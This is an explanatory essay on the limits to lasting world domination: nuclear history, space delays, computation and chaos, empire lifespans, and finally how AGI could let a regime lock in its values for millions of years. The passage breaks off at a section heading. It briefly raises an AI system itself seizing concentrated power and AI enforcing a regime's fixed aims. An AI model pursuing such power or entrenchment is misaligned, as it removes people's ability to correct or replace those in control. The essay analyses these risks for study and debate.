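In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected as many as 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industry. But it did not think the bombing alone would force a Soviet surrender or keep the Soviet army from overrunning much of Western Europe, so the United States could still have faced a long conventional war.

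The United States first tried to keep control of nuclear weapons by agreement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs.

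The Soviet Union objected to the order of these steps. It would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs, and it expected an American majority in the new authority. It proposed instead that all countries ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and discuss control afterwards, which would have left the United States with no assurance that others were complying. At the end of 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

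A softer plan than Baruch's would probably have failed too, though some historians blame his insistence on ending the veto. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and already had spies inside the American one. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need up to 20 years. They took four, and their first bomb closely copied an American design.

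The American nuclear monopoly was not a conclusive test. Few Americans wanted another war, so the United States never found out how much it could have achieved by threatening one. By 1955 it had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons, and if no other country had had any, Stalin's successors might have had to accept most of its demands. Its lead was large, but it was a lead in destructive power and did not last long enough.

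### What speed and a large lead would change

Messages now cross the world in under a second. According to Brilliant Maps, a traveller from London could reach almost any point on Earth within 40 days in 1914 and within two days in 2016. So delay mostly no longer limits a state's rule on Earth. But supplying and protecting an army overseas is still expensive, and the differences between people that Alesina and Spolaore describe remain. Fast communication may widen those differences, since a separatist in a remote province can now reach supporters as quickly as the government can reach its governor there.

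Rivals are a more lasting limit because they adopt the same inventions. Taagepera suggested in 1978 that Europeans built their overseas empires when they could conquer faster than their technology spread. Their advantage shrank as the people they had conquered acquired the technology, and most of the empires broke up. Nuclear weapons have made catching up much easier in one respect, because a rival no longer needs equal strength to survive. A country far too weak to defeat the United States can still deter an invasion if it can probably destroy a few American cities.

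Much faster technological progress could shorten the lead a state needs to rule the world. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the present pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress today, longer than the American nuclear monopoly lasted. But the leader would still have only six months to act, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slow experiments and human decisions to speed up much less than other work. To rule the world, a state would have to disarm its nuclear rivals or defend against them before they caught up, and then govern their populations. An automated army might let it govern them with far fewer people than it would have needed in 1949.

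### Delay returns in space

Beyond Earth, delay becomes a limit again, and under known physics no invention can remove it. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. A signal to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, would take more than four years, so sending a question and receiving the answer would take about eight and a half years.

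By Taagepera's rule of a week, Mars would be easy to govern. A signal travels about 1,200 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun in seven days, far beyond Pluto, so the whole inhabited solar system could be in closer touch with its capital than London was with Rome. Moving soldiers to Mars would still take months with present rockets. A signal from Proxima Centauri would take about 220 weeks to reach Earth. If a colony there rebelled, Earth would learn of it after just over four years, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 42 to arrive. The rebels would have almost 47 years to prepare.

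Whether those preparations would save them is disputed. In *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres expects colonies to grow apart in their bodies and values, with no government able to keep the peace between them. Each would have reason to fear a sudden attack and perhaps to strike first. Physics gives this fear some support. One kilogram moving at 99% of the speed of light has the energy of about 130 megatons of TNT, nearly nine times that of Castle Bravo. Launched from ten light years away, it would arrive about five weeks after the light from its launch, so even a defender who saw that light immediately would have little warning.

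Others think the defender would have the advantage. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill takes seriously the possibility that settled star systems could hold out against attack indefinitely. An invader has to bring everything across light years and slow down on arrival, while the defender has the energy of a whole star. Even a thin cloud of dust can destroy a very fast projectile. The attacker would also be aiming with information that was years old, at people who might have spread out among thousands of habitats.

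These arguments are partly about different aims. Destroying a planet may be easy while conquering a dispersed civilisation is very hard. If so, a distant centre could threaten its colonies but not govern them. Nobody has built the weapons or defences involved, so confidence either way seems premature. But a government that wanted to remain supreme would have reason to act before the question was settled. One task Forethought lists for a dominant institution is preventing others from leaving to colonise space, which would be far easier while everyone still lived around one star.

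## Nature: how far technological power can still grow

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, estimates that humanity uses about 200 petawatt-hours of energy a year (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours) and that the Sun gives off about 3 million billion, more than ten trillion times as much. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, or roughly tenfold a century, it would take some 1,300 years to match the Sun's output.

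Most of that growth would have to happen away from Earth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If reactors on Earth produced 50 times as much energy as humanity uses now, their heat would warm the planet about as much as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Energy use growing at 2.3% a year would reach that level in about 170 years. A civilisation that stays on Earth would therefore reach its energy limit much sooner than one that can build in space, where the limit is distant.

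People could also learn to make much more than they can now. Biologists have identified billions of proteins, but Nielsen thinks they have a basic understanding of only a tiny handful. In his 2026 talk, he adds that nobody will ever invent most possible technologies, because the number of possible designs grows too fast for anyone to explore them all. Technology doesn't seem close to any general ceiling. But a ruler with a trillion times more energy would not be proportionally better at getting what he wanted.

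### What the Sun's whole output could not compute

Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, a minimum that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Today's chips use far more. A hypothetical computer might reach this minimum and test one setting of $n$ on-off switches for each bit it erased. If only one setting is right and a wrong one gives no clue about it, the computer may have to try all $2^n$. With all the energy humanity uses in a year, it could try every setting of 137 switches. With the Sun's whole output for a year, which is more than ten trillion times as much energy, it could try every setting of 181 switches.

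Ciphers are problems of this kind, because cryptographers try to make sure that a wrong key gives no clue to the right one. Many ciphers use 256-bit keys, so even a ruler with all the Sun's energy could not read a dissident's letter by having an ordinary computer try every key, though he could still arrest the dissident and demand the key. A quantum computer would need far fewer steps to find it, but it would have to take most of them one after another, and even at a million billion steps a second the search would last much longer than the age of the universe.

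Most problems outside cryptography do offer clues. A protein can fold into far more shapes than any computer could check one by one, yet AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well because they have a lot in common. Nielsen (2025) points out in *ASI existential risk* that AlphaFold and similar systems learned from data that was already public. Explosive growth in the number of possibilities is therefore a firm limit only when there is no pattern to exploit, and it's hard to know in advance whether there is one.

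### The weather in two weeks' time

Even when a computer can do the calculation, the measurements it starts from may not be good enough. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple computer model of the weather with a number from an earlier printout. He typed 0.506, while the computer had been using 0.506127. The new forecast followed the old one for a while, but the difference doubled about every four simulated days, and in the second month the two forecasts no longer resembled each other at all. Systems that magnify small differences in this way are called chaotic.

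Suppose that the error in a forecast starts at size $e_0$, doubles every $d$ days, and makes the forecast useless once it reaches $E$. The forecast is then useful for

$$T = d \log_2 \frac{E}{e_0}$$

days. If errors double every two days and the first error is 1% of the useless level, the forecast lasts about 13 days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would add only 20 days. To forecast the weather on a particular day next year, they would have to be about $10^{53}$ times more accurate.

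The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this, because small disturbances, such as those around a thundercloud, grow much faster than large ones. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes could be forecast at most about 15 days ahead, compared with about ten at the time. This figure is disputed. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim got useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead from an AI weather model, but they used hindsight to choose the starting conditions, and such models may underestimate how fast tiny errors grow. Even if they are right, the limit on forecasting is only about three times current performance, while the limit on energy is trillions of times away.

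The forecasts that chaos rules out are mostly those of particular events. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next summer, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January. Chaos can also help someone who wants to control a system, since a small push can have a large effect. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers sent a satellite to a comet that its designers had never meant it to reach. They needed little fuel, because small, well-timed burns changed its path enormously when it next passed the Moon. But they knew almost exactly where the satellite was and could correct its course along the way, whereas nobody knows which small push would turn a hurricane.

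### Facts that take decades to find out

More intelligence also doesn't remove the need to wait for results. Nielsen expects AI to speed up science greatly, but accepts that scientists can't deduce everything from first principles and have to observe many facts, some over long periods.

Engineers can sometimes shorten the wait for a flaw to appear. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, went into service in 1952, and two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to simulate the pressure changes of flight. The fuselage had already made about 1,200 real flights, and after some 1,800 simulated ones the metal cracked and the cabin burst. The test compressed years of flying into a few weeks, but only because the investigators already suspected metal fatigue.

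Asbestos can cause cancer 40 years after somebody inhales it, and there is no quick laboratory test for such a delayed effect. Nielsen suggests that robots could collect data on a much larger scale than people do, which would help with many questions. But watching a thousand patients for a year doesn't show what will happen to one of them in 40 years. A ruler who wanted to know how a new kind of schooling affected adults would still have to wait for the children to grow up.

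### Castle Bravo

Physicists badly misjudged the power of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb they had designed themselves and tested on Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. It released 15 megatons instead of the expected 6. The device weighed about 23,500 pounds, and an aircraft could have carried a bomb of the same design. According to the Nuclear Museum, the cloud rose to 130,000 feet and the explosion left a crater 6,500 feet wide and 250 feet deep. It also destroyed many of the instruments meant to measure it, and the firing crew had to shelter from the fallout in their bunker for hours.

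The organisers got the wind wrong as well. It had been blowing north the day before, but it turned towards inhabited islands to the east, and the scientific director, Alvin Graves, let the test go ahead. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, reports that fallout reached several of these islands within hours. The Americans had to evacuate three atolls, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. The fallout also sickened the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. No other American nuclear test caused such immediate harm to civilians.

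Some of the harm took years to appear. In 1957 American officials declared Rongelap Atoll safe, and its people went home. Within a few years islanders began to develop thyroid tumours, especially those who had been children in 1954, and in 1985 the whole community left again.

Nielsen gives the usual explanation for the extra yield, that the designers did not expect the isotope lithium-7, about 60% of the lithium in the bomb, to turn into tritium, which fuels fusion. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, uses Bravo to show how skilled scientists can get a badly wrong answer from a model that leaves something out.

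That explanation is probably wrong. The designers did know little about lithium-7. A paper published on the day of the test put the reaction rate at less than a sixth of what Los Alamos estimated four months later. But Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that when Los Alamos scientists simulated the bomb with modern software, lithium-7 added little to its yield. A colleague at Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, got similar results with different software. Outsiders can't easily check these simulations because the software is secret. Bates and Chadwick suspect errors elsewhere in the original calculations, perhaps about how materials behave under extreme conditions, but concede that nobody may ever fully understand what went wrong. If they are right about lithium-7, weapon designers spent decades building better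 hydrogen bombs while many of them believed a false explanation of their biggest surprise.

Nielsen is glad that physicists did better with an earlier and more important prediction. In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller examined whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth, and concluded that it could not.

### How much intelligence adds to power

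Nielsen thinks a deep understanding of nature always gives people more power to do both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons, and he doesn't see how people could have had the semiconductors and medicine without the weapons. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that technological power is "an ambivalent achievement" and that its danger is intrinsic. Nielsen worries most about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Such a system would still be subject to physics, economics and the limits of computation, but he expects it to remove many of the bottlenecks that slow science today. In his view, whether it obeys people matters less than how much power it gives to whoever controls it, even if that is the system itself.

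The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their joint work, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from its development into products and the spread of those products. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. People then have to adopt the editor and change how they work, and tests of the model can't show whether they will find it useful. Electricity spread slowly for this reason. American factories began to install electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their buildings around the motors.

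In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so governments and companies have many opportunities to intervene. They think this would remain true even if AI systems improved themselves, because many limits on the systems' power are external. The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent, and that their account of how people and AI will divide work does not cover it.

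Biology offers some evidence for each view. In February 2026 Nielsen reported that AI could predict protein structures well enough to help design new proteins, and he saw very early signs of a wider acceleration in science. Many of the best-selling drugs are proteins that people partly designed, but AI had not designed any of them. AlphaFold's breakthrough had come about five years earlier, and a new drug commonly takes ten years or more to reach patients, so the lack of AI-designed drugs among the best sellers fits both views. AI had sped up one step of drug development, but trials still took as long as before.

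Work on designing viruses, which doctors could use for gene therapy, was further behind. Some experts told Nielsen they doubted that AI would ever design viruses to order, while others were convinced it would. What these systems can do also depends heavily on their data. The Arc Institute trained its model Evo 2 on about 128,000 genomes but, for safety, left out the viruses that infect people, animals and plants, so it performs extremely badly on human viruses. Someone with the missing data could probably train it to do better. The limit here is therefore experimental data, and a more capable model would not necessarily remove it.

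Narayanan and Kapoor's argument seems strongest for uses of AI that need customers, permits and trained staff. A hospital can't use a new treatment until regulators approve it and doctors learn how to give it, but someone who wants to use a discovery as a weapon needs no approval or customers. Nielsen points out that societies often have to defend themselves through coordinated changes, which take much longer than discovering a new threat. The slow institutions that delay the treatment may therefore also delay the defence against the weapon, so slow adoption could limit the benefits of AI more than it limits the worst harms.

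### Breaking a system and steering it

Someone who wants to break a system may need to find only one weakness. Suppose an electricity grid depends on 100 parts, and its operators have a 99% chance of protecting each part for a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that they protect all 100 is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

Knowledge of how to break things also lasts longer than knowledge of how to run them. The physics of a bomb doesn't change, and a written recipe is easy to copy. But a weather forecast is useless after two weeks, and the shipper in Hayek's example has to find out every week which steamers are half empty. Anyone steering a system has to keep measuring it, because an error that was harmless last month may have grown since.

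Still, a recipe is rarely enough by itself. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to bring about the end of the world, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Nielsen cites a historian's claim that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed only dozens because it had no good way to spread the poison. The surroundings matter too, since a disease that would devastate one population may hardly affect another that is already immune.

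Steering can also work very well when mistakes are small and soon become visible. Over the last 50 years, airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50, largely because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers changed their aircraft, without needing to predict every fault in advance. This method depends on surviving the mistakes, so it would not have helped if the calculation about the atmosphere had been wrong.

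Von Neumann expected safety to come from "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", and did not think anyone could write a complete recipe for surviving technology. A ruler with enough energy could destroy a rebellious province in a morning with decades-old knowledge, but to keep it fed and obedient, he would have to find out what was happening there for as long as he ruled it.

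## Time: how long regimes and institutions have lasted

A ruler who has overcome every other limit can still run out of time. Researchers who study how long regimes last usually estimate a hazard rate, the chance that a regime still standing will end in the coming year. If this chance is $h$ in every year, the share of regimes that last at least $t$ years is

$$S(t) = (1-h)^t.$$

Suppose a regime's yearly chance of ending, $h$, is 0.5%. Half of all regimes would then end within about 138 years, because $0.995^{138}$ is about one half, and one in 150 would last a thousand years. For half of them to last a million years, $h$ would have to be about one in 1.4 million, some 7,000 times lower.

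### Constant and rising risk

If the hazard rate is constant, a state that has stood for 300 years is as likely to end next year as one founded last week. Radioactive atoms behave like this, but a person's risk of dying doubles roughly every six to seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

If a state's risk of ending started at 0.2% a year, rose steadily to 0.8% by its 200th year and then stayed there, about 37% of such states would reach their 200th year, the same share as with a constant risk of 0.5%. But only about one in 1,700 would last a thousand years, compared with one in 150 at the constant risk. Researchers therefore can't learn much from average lifespans about whether states become more likely to end as they age, and have to look at how many end at each age.

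### Counting empires

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman 2011) analysed how long 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600 lasted, using dates compiled by Taagepera. They lasted about 220 years on average, and their lifespans fitted a constant chance of ending of about 0.45% a year, regardless of an empire's age. In the data reprinted in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, 14 empires lasted less than a century, compared with 15 expected at a constant rate, and four lasted at least five centuries, the same as expected. Later empires didn't last longer than earlier ones, and if anything their lifespans tended to be slightly shorter.

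With only 41 cases, Arbesman could have missed a moderate rise in risk with age. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), the ecologist Marten Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues analysed 324 states from before 1800 and checked the result against a second database of 291 societies. For each age, they compared the number of states that ended with the number that had survived until then. The risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. According to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), the form of government made very little difference.

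*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) reaches a similar result to Arbesman's using a different list of empires. The median lifespan of its 168 empires was 210 years, close to the 207 that a constant rate of collapse predicts. A statistical test found no significant departure from a constant rate, though Ciliberti points out that this does not prove the rate is constant.

| Study | Sample | Average lifespan | Risk of ending |
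|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman | 41 empires, 3000 BC to AD 600 | 220 years | Constant |
| Scheffer and colleagues | 324 states, 2000 BC to AD 1800 | About 200 years | Rises for two centuries, then level |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires over five millennia | 298 years | Constant |

Individual states may age even if the rate at which states end is constant for the whole group. Suppose half of all new states have a fixed 1% risk of ending each year and the other half 0.2%. The average risk starts at 0.6%, but after 200 years most of the fragile states are gone and the average among the survivors is about 0.33%, although no state has become safer. If each state also grew frailer with age, the two effects could cancel out and leave the average constant. The loss of fragile states could also produce the levelling off that Scheffer and colleagues found, so their result doesn't show that old states stop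 ageing.

There is only a little direct evidence of ageing. Systems close to a breakdown often recover more slowly from each shock. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes the Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States, which had crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and took longer to recover each time. Scheffer told Resource that most premodern states have left no data of this kind.

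### When a state ends

All these results depend on dates that historians dispute. The Byzantine Empire could be said to have ended in 1204, when Crusaders seized Constantinople and partitioned the empire, or in 1453, when the Ottomans took the city. Arbesman's data give Rome 400 years and Byzantium another 350. Ciliberti's source lists them as one empire that lasted more than a thousand years, but lists every Chinese dynasty separately. Taagepera later measured how long a state kept more than half of its greatest area, which makes an empire that shrank slowly look short-lived.

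Scheffer and colleagues took most of their dates from a database that one of them, Luke Kemp, describes in a separate chapter, *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024). Kemp explains that the dates follow the consensus of experts, who have no common definition of a state's end. Rome's change from republic to empire can count as an ending, as can a coup that installs a new Chinese dynasty. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which hosts the database, also offers a stricter version in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

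Kemp left out 30 societies, including Venice, the Papal States and Elam (in what is now Iran), because their dates were too uncertain or because they might not have been states. Elam lasted 1,000 years according to Arbesman's data and about 2,000 according to Ciliberti's. Leaving out long-lived cases makes old states look more fragile than they were. This matters most for the oldest states, because few lasted that long, so it probably can't explain a steep rise in fragility in the first two centuries.

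Missing short-lived states could explain more of the apparent rise in risk as states age. A kingdom that fell apart after five years may have left no inscriptions or coins, and historians may not call something a state until it has lasted a while. Both would make the risk to young states look lower than it was, so risk would appear to rise with age even if it were constant. The evidence that states become more fragile with age is therefore weaker than the size of the sample suggests.

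The studies agree that a typical premodern state or empire lasted two or three centuries, which fits a risk of ending of a few tenths of a per cent a year. None of them found that this risk fell towards zero as states grew old, as it would have to for any state to last a million years. Scheffer says that technology and international trade may stabilise modern states, and that it is unclear whether the pattern applies to them.

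### What brought them down

The immediate causes include conquest, coups, droughts and earthquakes. The same drought can ruin one state and do little harm to another. The archaeologist Tim Kohler, another of Scheffer's co-authors, told Washington State University that such events are often only triggers, whose effect depends on the society's internal condition. The group suggests that growing inequality, environmental damage, increasing complexity and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense could weaken a state over two centuries. Their analysis of lifespans can't show which of these mattered.

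A simulation can at least separate the causes, although its results depend on what the modeller puts in. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* modelled farming states in the Old World. About 30% of the simulated states broke down after population growth produced more members of the elite than there were positions for them, and neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires had few rivals able to invade them, and all of them collapsed from within.

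Small yearly risks from separate causes roughly add up, so it is possible to estimate how much longer a state might last if it had no rivals. If conquest accounted for 70% of a total risk of 0.5% a year, a state that nobody could conquer would still have a risk of 0.15% a year, and its median life would rise from 138 years to about 460. Even if most of the other causes were also removed, a single remaining cause with a risk of 0.1% a year would keep the median below 700 years. To last a million years, a regime would have to guard almost perfectly against everything that could end it, including causes that nobody had thought of.

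### Heirs who stop believing

The totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived compared with most empires. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four, and foreign armies removed both. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 74 years and fell without being conquered. In a book chapter previewed on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or only happened to be. If their short lives were an accident, a future regime could learn from their mistakes and last much longer.

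Caplan thinks succession is the main problem. A founder may be willing to kill millions of people for an idea, but the regime keeps its character only if his heirs are equally committed. After Stalin died, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese live fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets.

Heirs to a totalitarian state lose their commitment partly because they can compare their country with freer ones. If the government cut its future leaders off from the outside world to prevent this, they would not know about the better weapons and industries its rivals were developing, and the state would become less secure as it fell behind. Caplan concludes that a world government would be especially dangerous, because its heirs would have no freer country to compare it with.

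The end of the Soviet Union fits this account fairly well. Mikhail Gorbachev travelled in Western Europe in the 1970s, and later recalled wondering why Soviet citizens lived worse than people there. Alexander Yakovlev, who helped design his reforms, had studied in New York and spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. But Gorbachev wanted to improve socialism rather than end it. He also faced falling oil revenue, shortages and nationalist movements in the Soviet republics, which might have led even a leader who had never seen the West to attempt some reform.

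Comparison can also have the opposite effect. Chinese leaders studied the Soviet collapse, and in 2012 Xi Jinping blamed it on officials whose ideals had wavered. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland for several years as a teenager, yet he has kept his family in power in North Korea since he took over in 2011. He may not need to believe in the system to defend it, since he could lose his life if it fell. Caplan's argument seems more convincing for party officials, who can hope for a comfortable life under another government, than for a ruling family.

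A regime's aims are unlikely to survive for long even if its heirs are very loyal. Suppose that a new leader takes over every 20 years and has a 95% chance of keeping to the founder's aims. After about 270 years, there is an even chance that at least one leader has abandoned them. A million years would involve 50,000 handovers, and for an even chance that every leader kept to the aims, each could have no more than about a 1 in 72,000 chance of defecting. To last that long, a regime would have to choose its leaders with a reliability that no human institution has approached, or find some technology that made successors unnecessary.

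### Rot

In *Will World Government Rot?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argues that organisations and other complex systems often "rot", becoming more tangled, rigid and weak as they age. Ecosystems and industries with many competing firms tend to keep improving, while single organisms, computer programs and empires tend to decay. He asks which group a world government would resemble.

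Programmers add features to software in a hurry, so parts that used to be separate come to depend on each other. Each further change then takes more work, because it can break something elsewhere. Tidying up the structure helps for a while, but programmers nearly always end up discarding a large program and writing a new one. A government's rules can become entangled in a similar way. However, people outside a program decide when to replace it, and a world government would have nobody outside it. Old software can also last a long time when its users have no alternative. In the early 2020s, the American tax authority still kept its main records of individual taxpayers on a system from the 1960s.

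Legal history suggests that a government can sometimes repair itself. Legal systems also grow more complicated and harder to change, but Hanson mentions that the emperor Justinian had Roman law reorganised and simplified in the sixth century. His commissioners took three years to cut some three million lines of legal writing to about 150,000. A world government could do the same, perhaps more easily than a weak state could, although the officials and lawyers who benefited from the old rules would resist.

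Hanson's third comparison, with firms, is weaker. He concedes that a firm's risk of dying does not seem to depend on its age, and relies instead on evidence that older firms grow more slowly. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 25,000 North American companies that traded on stock markets between 1950 and 2009. Half of them were gone within about a decade, whatever their age at the start. But 45% of the exits were mergers and acquisitions, and only 8% were bankruptcies or liquidations. Most of these companies therefore did not die of rot in any obvious sense. Many disappeared because another company bought them, which could not happen to a world government.

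Hanson's comparison with concentrated industries is closer to the case of a world government, since it concerns what happens when competition disappears. He cites research finding that industries dominated by very few firms innovate much less. Two of the papers he lists examine an "inverted-U" relation, in which innovation is highest at a moderate level of competition. A world government would be at the bottom of that scale, with no competitors.

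In most of these cases, rivals end the rotten system. A rotten firm disappears when a better one takes its customers or buys it, and a rotten empire often falls to a healthier neighbour. A world government would have no rivals, so it might decay for centuries and stay in power. It could also become so weak that its provinces broke away. The largest empires in the simulation likewise collapsed without being conquered. Hanson suggests that a very simple government made of loosely connected parts might rot less, but he leaves this as a question. His argument gives more reason to expect a world government to govern badly than to end soon.

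### What lasted in the long-lived exceptions

A few institutions have lasted much longer than the averages, but this alone does not show that they found a way to survive. If a thousand institutions each had a 0.5% chance of ending every year, about seven would reach their thousandth year by luck. People can also easily call something the same institution when only part of it has survived.

Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* describes a study of the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911. The reigns ended at a constant rate, and half were over within ten years. Few dynasties lasted more than about 300 years, but the office of emperor survived for more than 2,100, with some interruptions, as one family after another seized it. A rebel who overthrew the emperor usually wanted to become emperor himself, so a successful rebellion tended to end the dynasty but preserve the office.

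The Catholic Church's survival is harder to attribute to luck, because with a 0.5% risk of ending each year, only about one institution in 23,000 would last two thousand years. Cardinals elect each pope and often choose an old man, so the Church has had far more practice at succession than any dynasty. It also has members in many countries, so no single conqueror could destroy it. Italian troops took Rome in 1870 and ended the pope's rule over central Italy, but the Church continued. It has lasted partly because it could survive without governing anyone by force. Japan's imperial family has likewise kept its position for well over a thousand years, mostly while other people ruled.

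The Church has also kept some beliefs for a very long time, and Catholics still recite a creed from the fourth century. But its views on how people should live together have changed a great deal. In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the proposition that everyone is free to adopt whatever religion they judge to be true. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom. Many Catholics see this as a development of older teaching, not a reversal, but Pius would probably not have wanted it. An institution can therefore outlive its leaders' political aims, even when it takes great care to preserve their teachings.

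North Korea's Kim family has held real power, but for much less time. It has ruled since 1948 and passed power from father to son twice. Its survival is less remarkable than it may seem, because if regimes had a 0.5% risk of falling each year, about two thirds would last 78 years. Lasting this long is more unusual for a modern dictatorship, and foreign help partly explains it, since Chinese troops saved the regime in 1950. The family and its methods have lasted better than its stated goals. North Korea removed the word "communism" from its constitution in 2009, and in early 2024 Kim Jong Un formally gave up on reunification with South Korea, for which his grandfather had started a war.

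## Whether advanced AI could make a regime last indefinitely

The Kim family has kept power in North Korea for three generations while giving up some of its founder's aims. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in*, from Forethought, that a future regime could keep both its power and its aims for millions of years. Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. The AI need not be superintelligent, and AI much worse than people at some things might be enough.

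To last indefinitely, a regime would have to preserve a detailed statement of its values without errors. It would also need AI systems that applied the statement faithfully in situations its founders had never imagined, and enough power to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are fairly confident that a regime could preserve its values and defend itself, but less confident that the AI systems would stay faithful. They don't expect all this to be possible as soon as somebody builds AGI, because AI with sufficiently stable goals might take longer to develop.

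### Copying values without errors

Writing already preserves values, but not in much detail. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of gene editing. With AGI, a regime could preserve a mind and ask it questions. The mind might be a whole-brain emulation (a working computer copy of a person's brain) or an AI system that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases. It could hold almost any set of values, from a commitment to democracy to reverence for one religion.

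A computer stores such a mind as a long string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, and faulty hardware occasionally changes one. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose a regime keeps an odd number $n$ of copies, and each bit in each copy has a chance $p$ of changing in a year, independently of the others. At the end of every year, a machine compares the copies and corrects any that disagree with the majority. The chance that the majority is wrong about a particular bit is

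$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The table shows what happens to a record of a trillion bits if $p$ is 1%, which is far worse than real hardware.

| Copies | Yearly chance that the majority is wrong about a bit | Wrong bits after a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | About half of them |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | About 440 million |
| 21 | 1 in 31,000 trillion | About 32 |
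| 31 | 1 in 380 billion trillion | Almost certainly none |

Going from 21 copies to 31 takes less than 50% more storage and makes errors about 12 million times rarer. Error-correcting codes can give the same protection with much less storage. A similar method works for calculations, in which several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. The hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so making a trillion-step calculation a million times longer requires just 50% more hardware per step.

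All of this assumes that errors are independent, but a meteorite that hits a computer damages all its bits at once. The regime would therefore keep copies in many places and replace any that it lost. If each of ten sites had an independent 1% chance of being destroyed each year, the regime would almost never lose all ten in the same year. But if an event that destroyed all ten happened once every 100,000 years on average, the record would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years.

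Toby Ord estimated the risk that a natural disaster would cause human extinction or unrecoverable collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect a civilisation of AI systems to do much better. AI systems don't catch biological diseases. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions do most of their worldwide damage by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, which matters less to machines that run on nuclear power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure about hacking, because in a highly centralised world a hacker might be able to exploit the same weaknesses everywhere.

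### From a record to a regime

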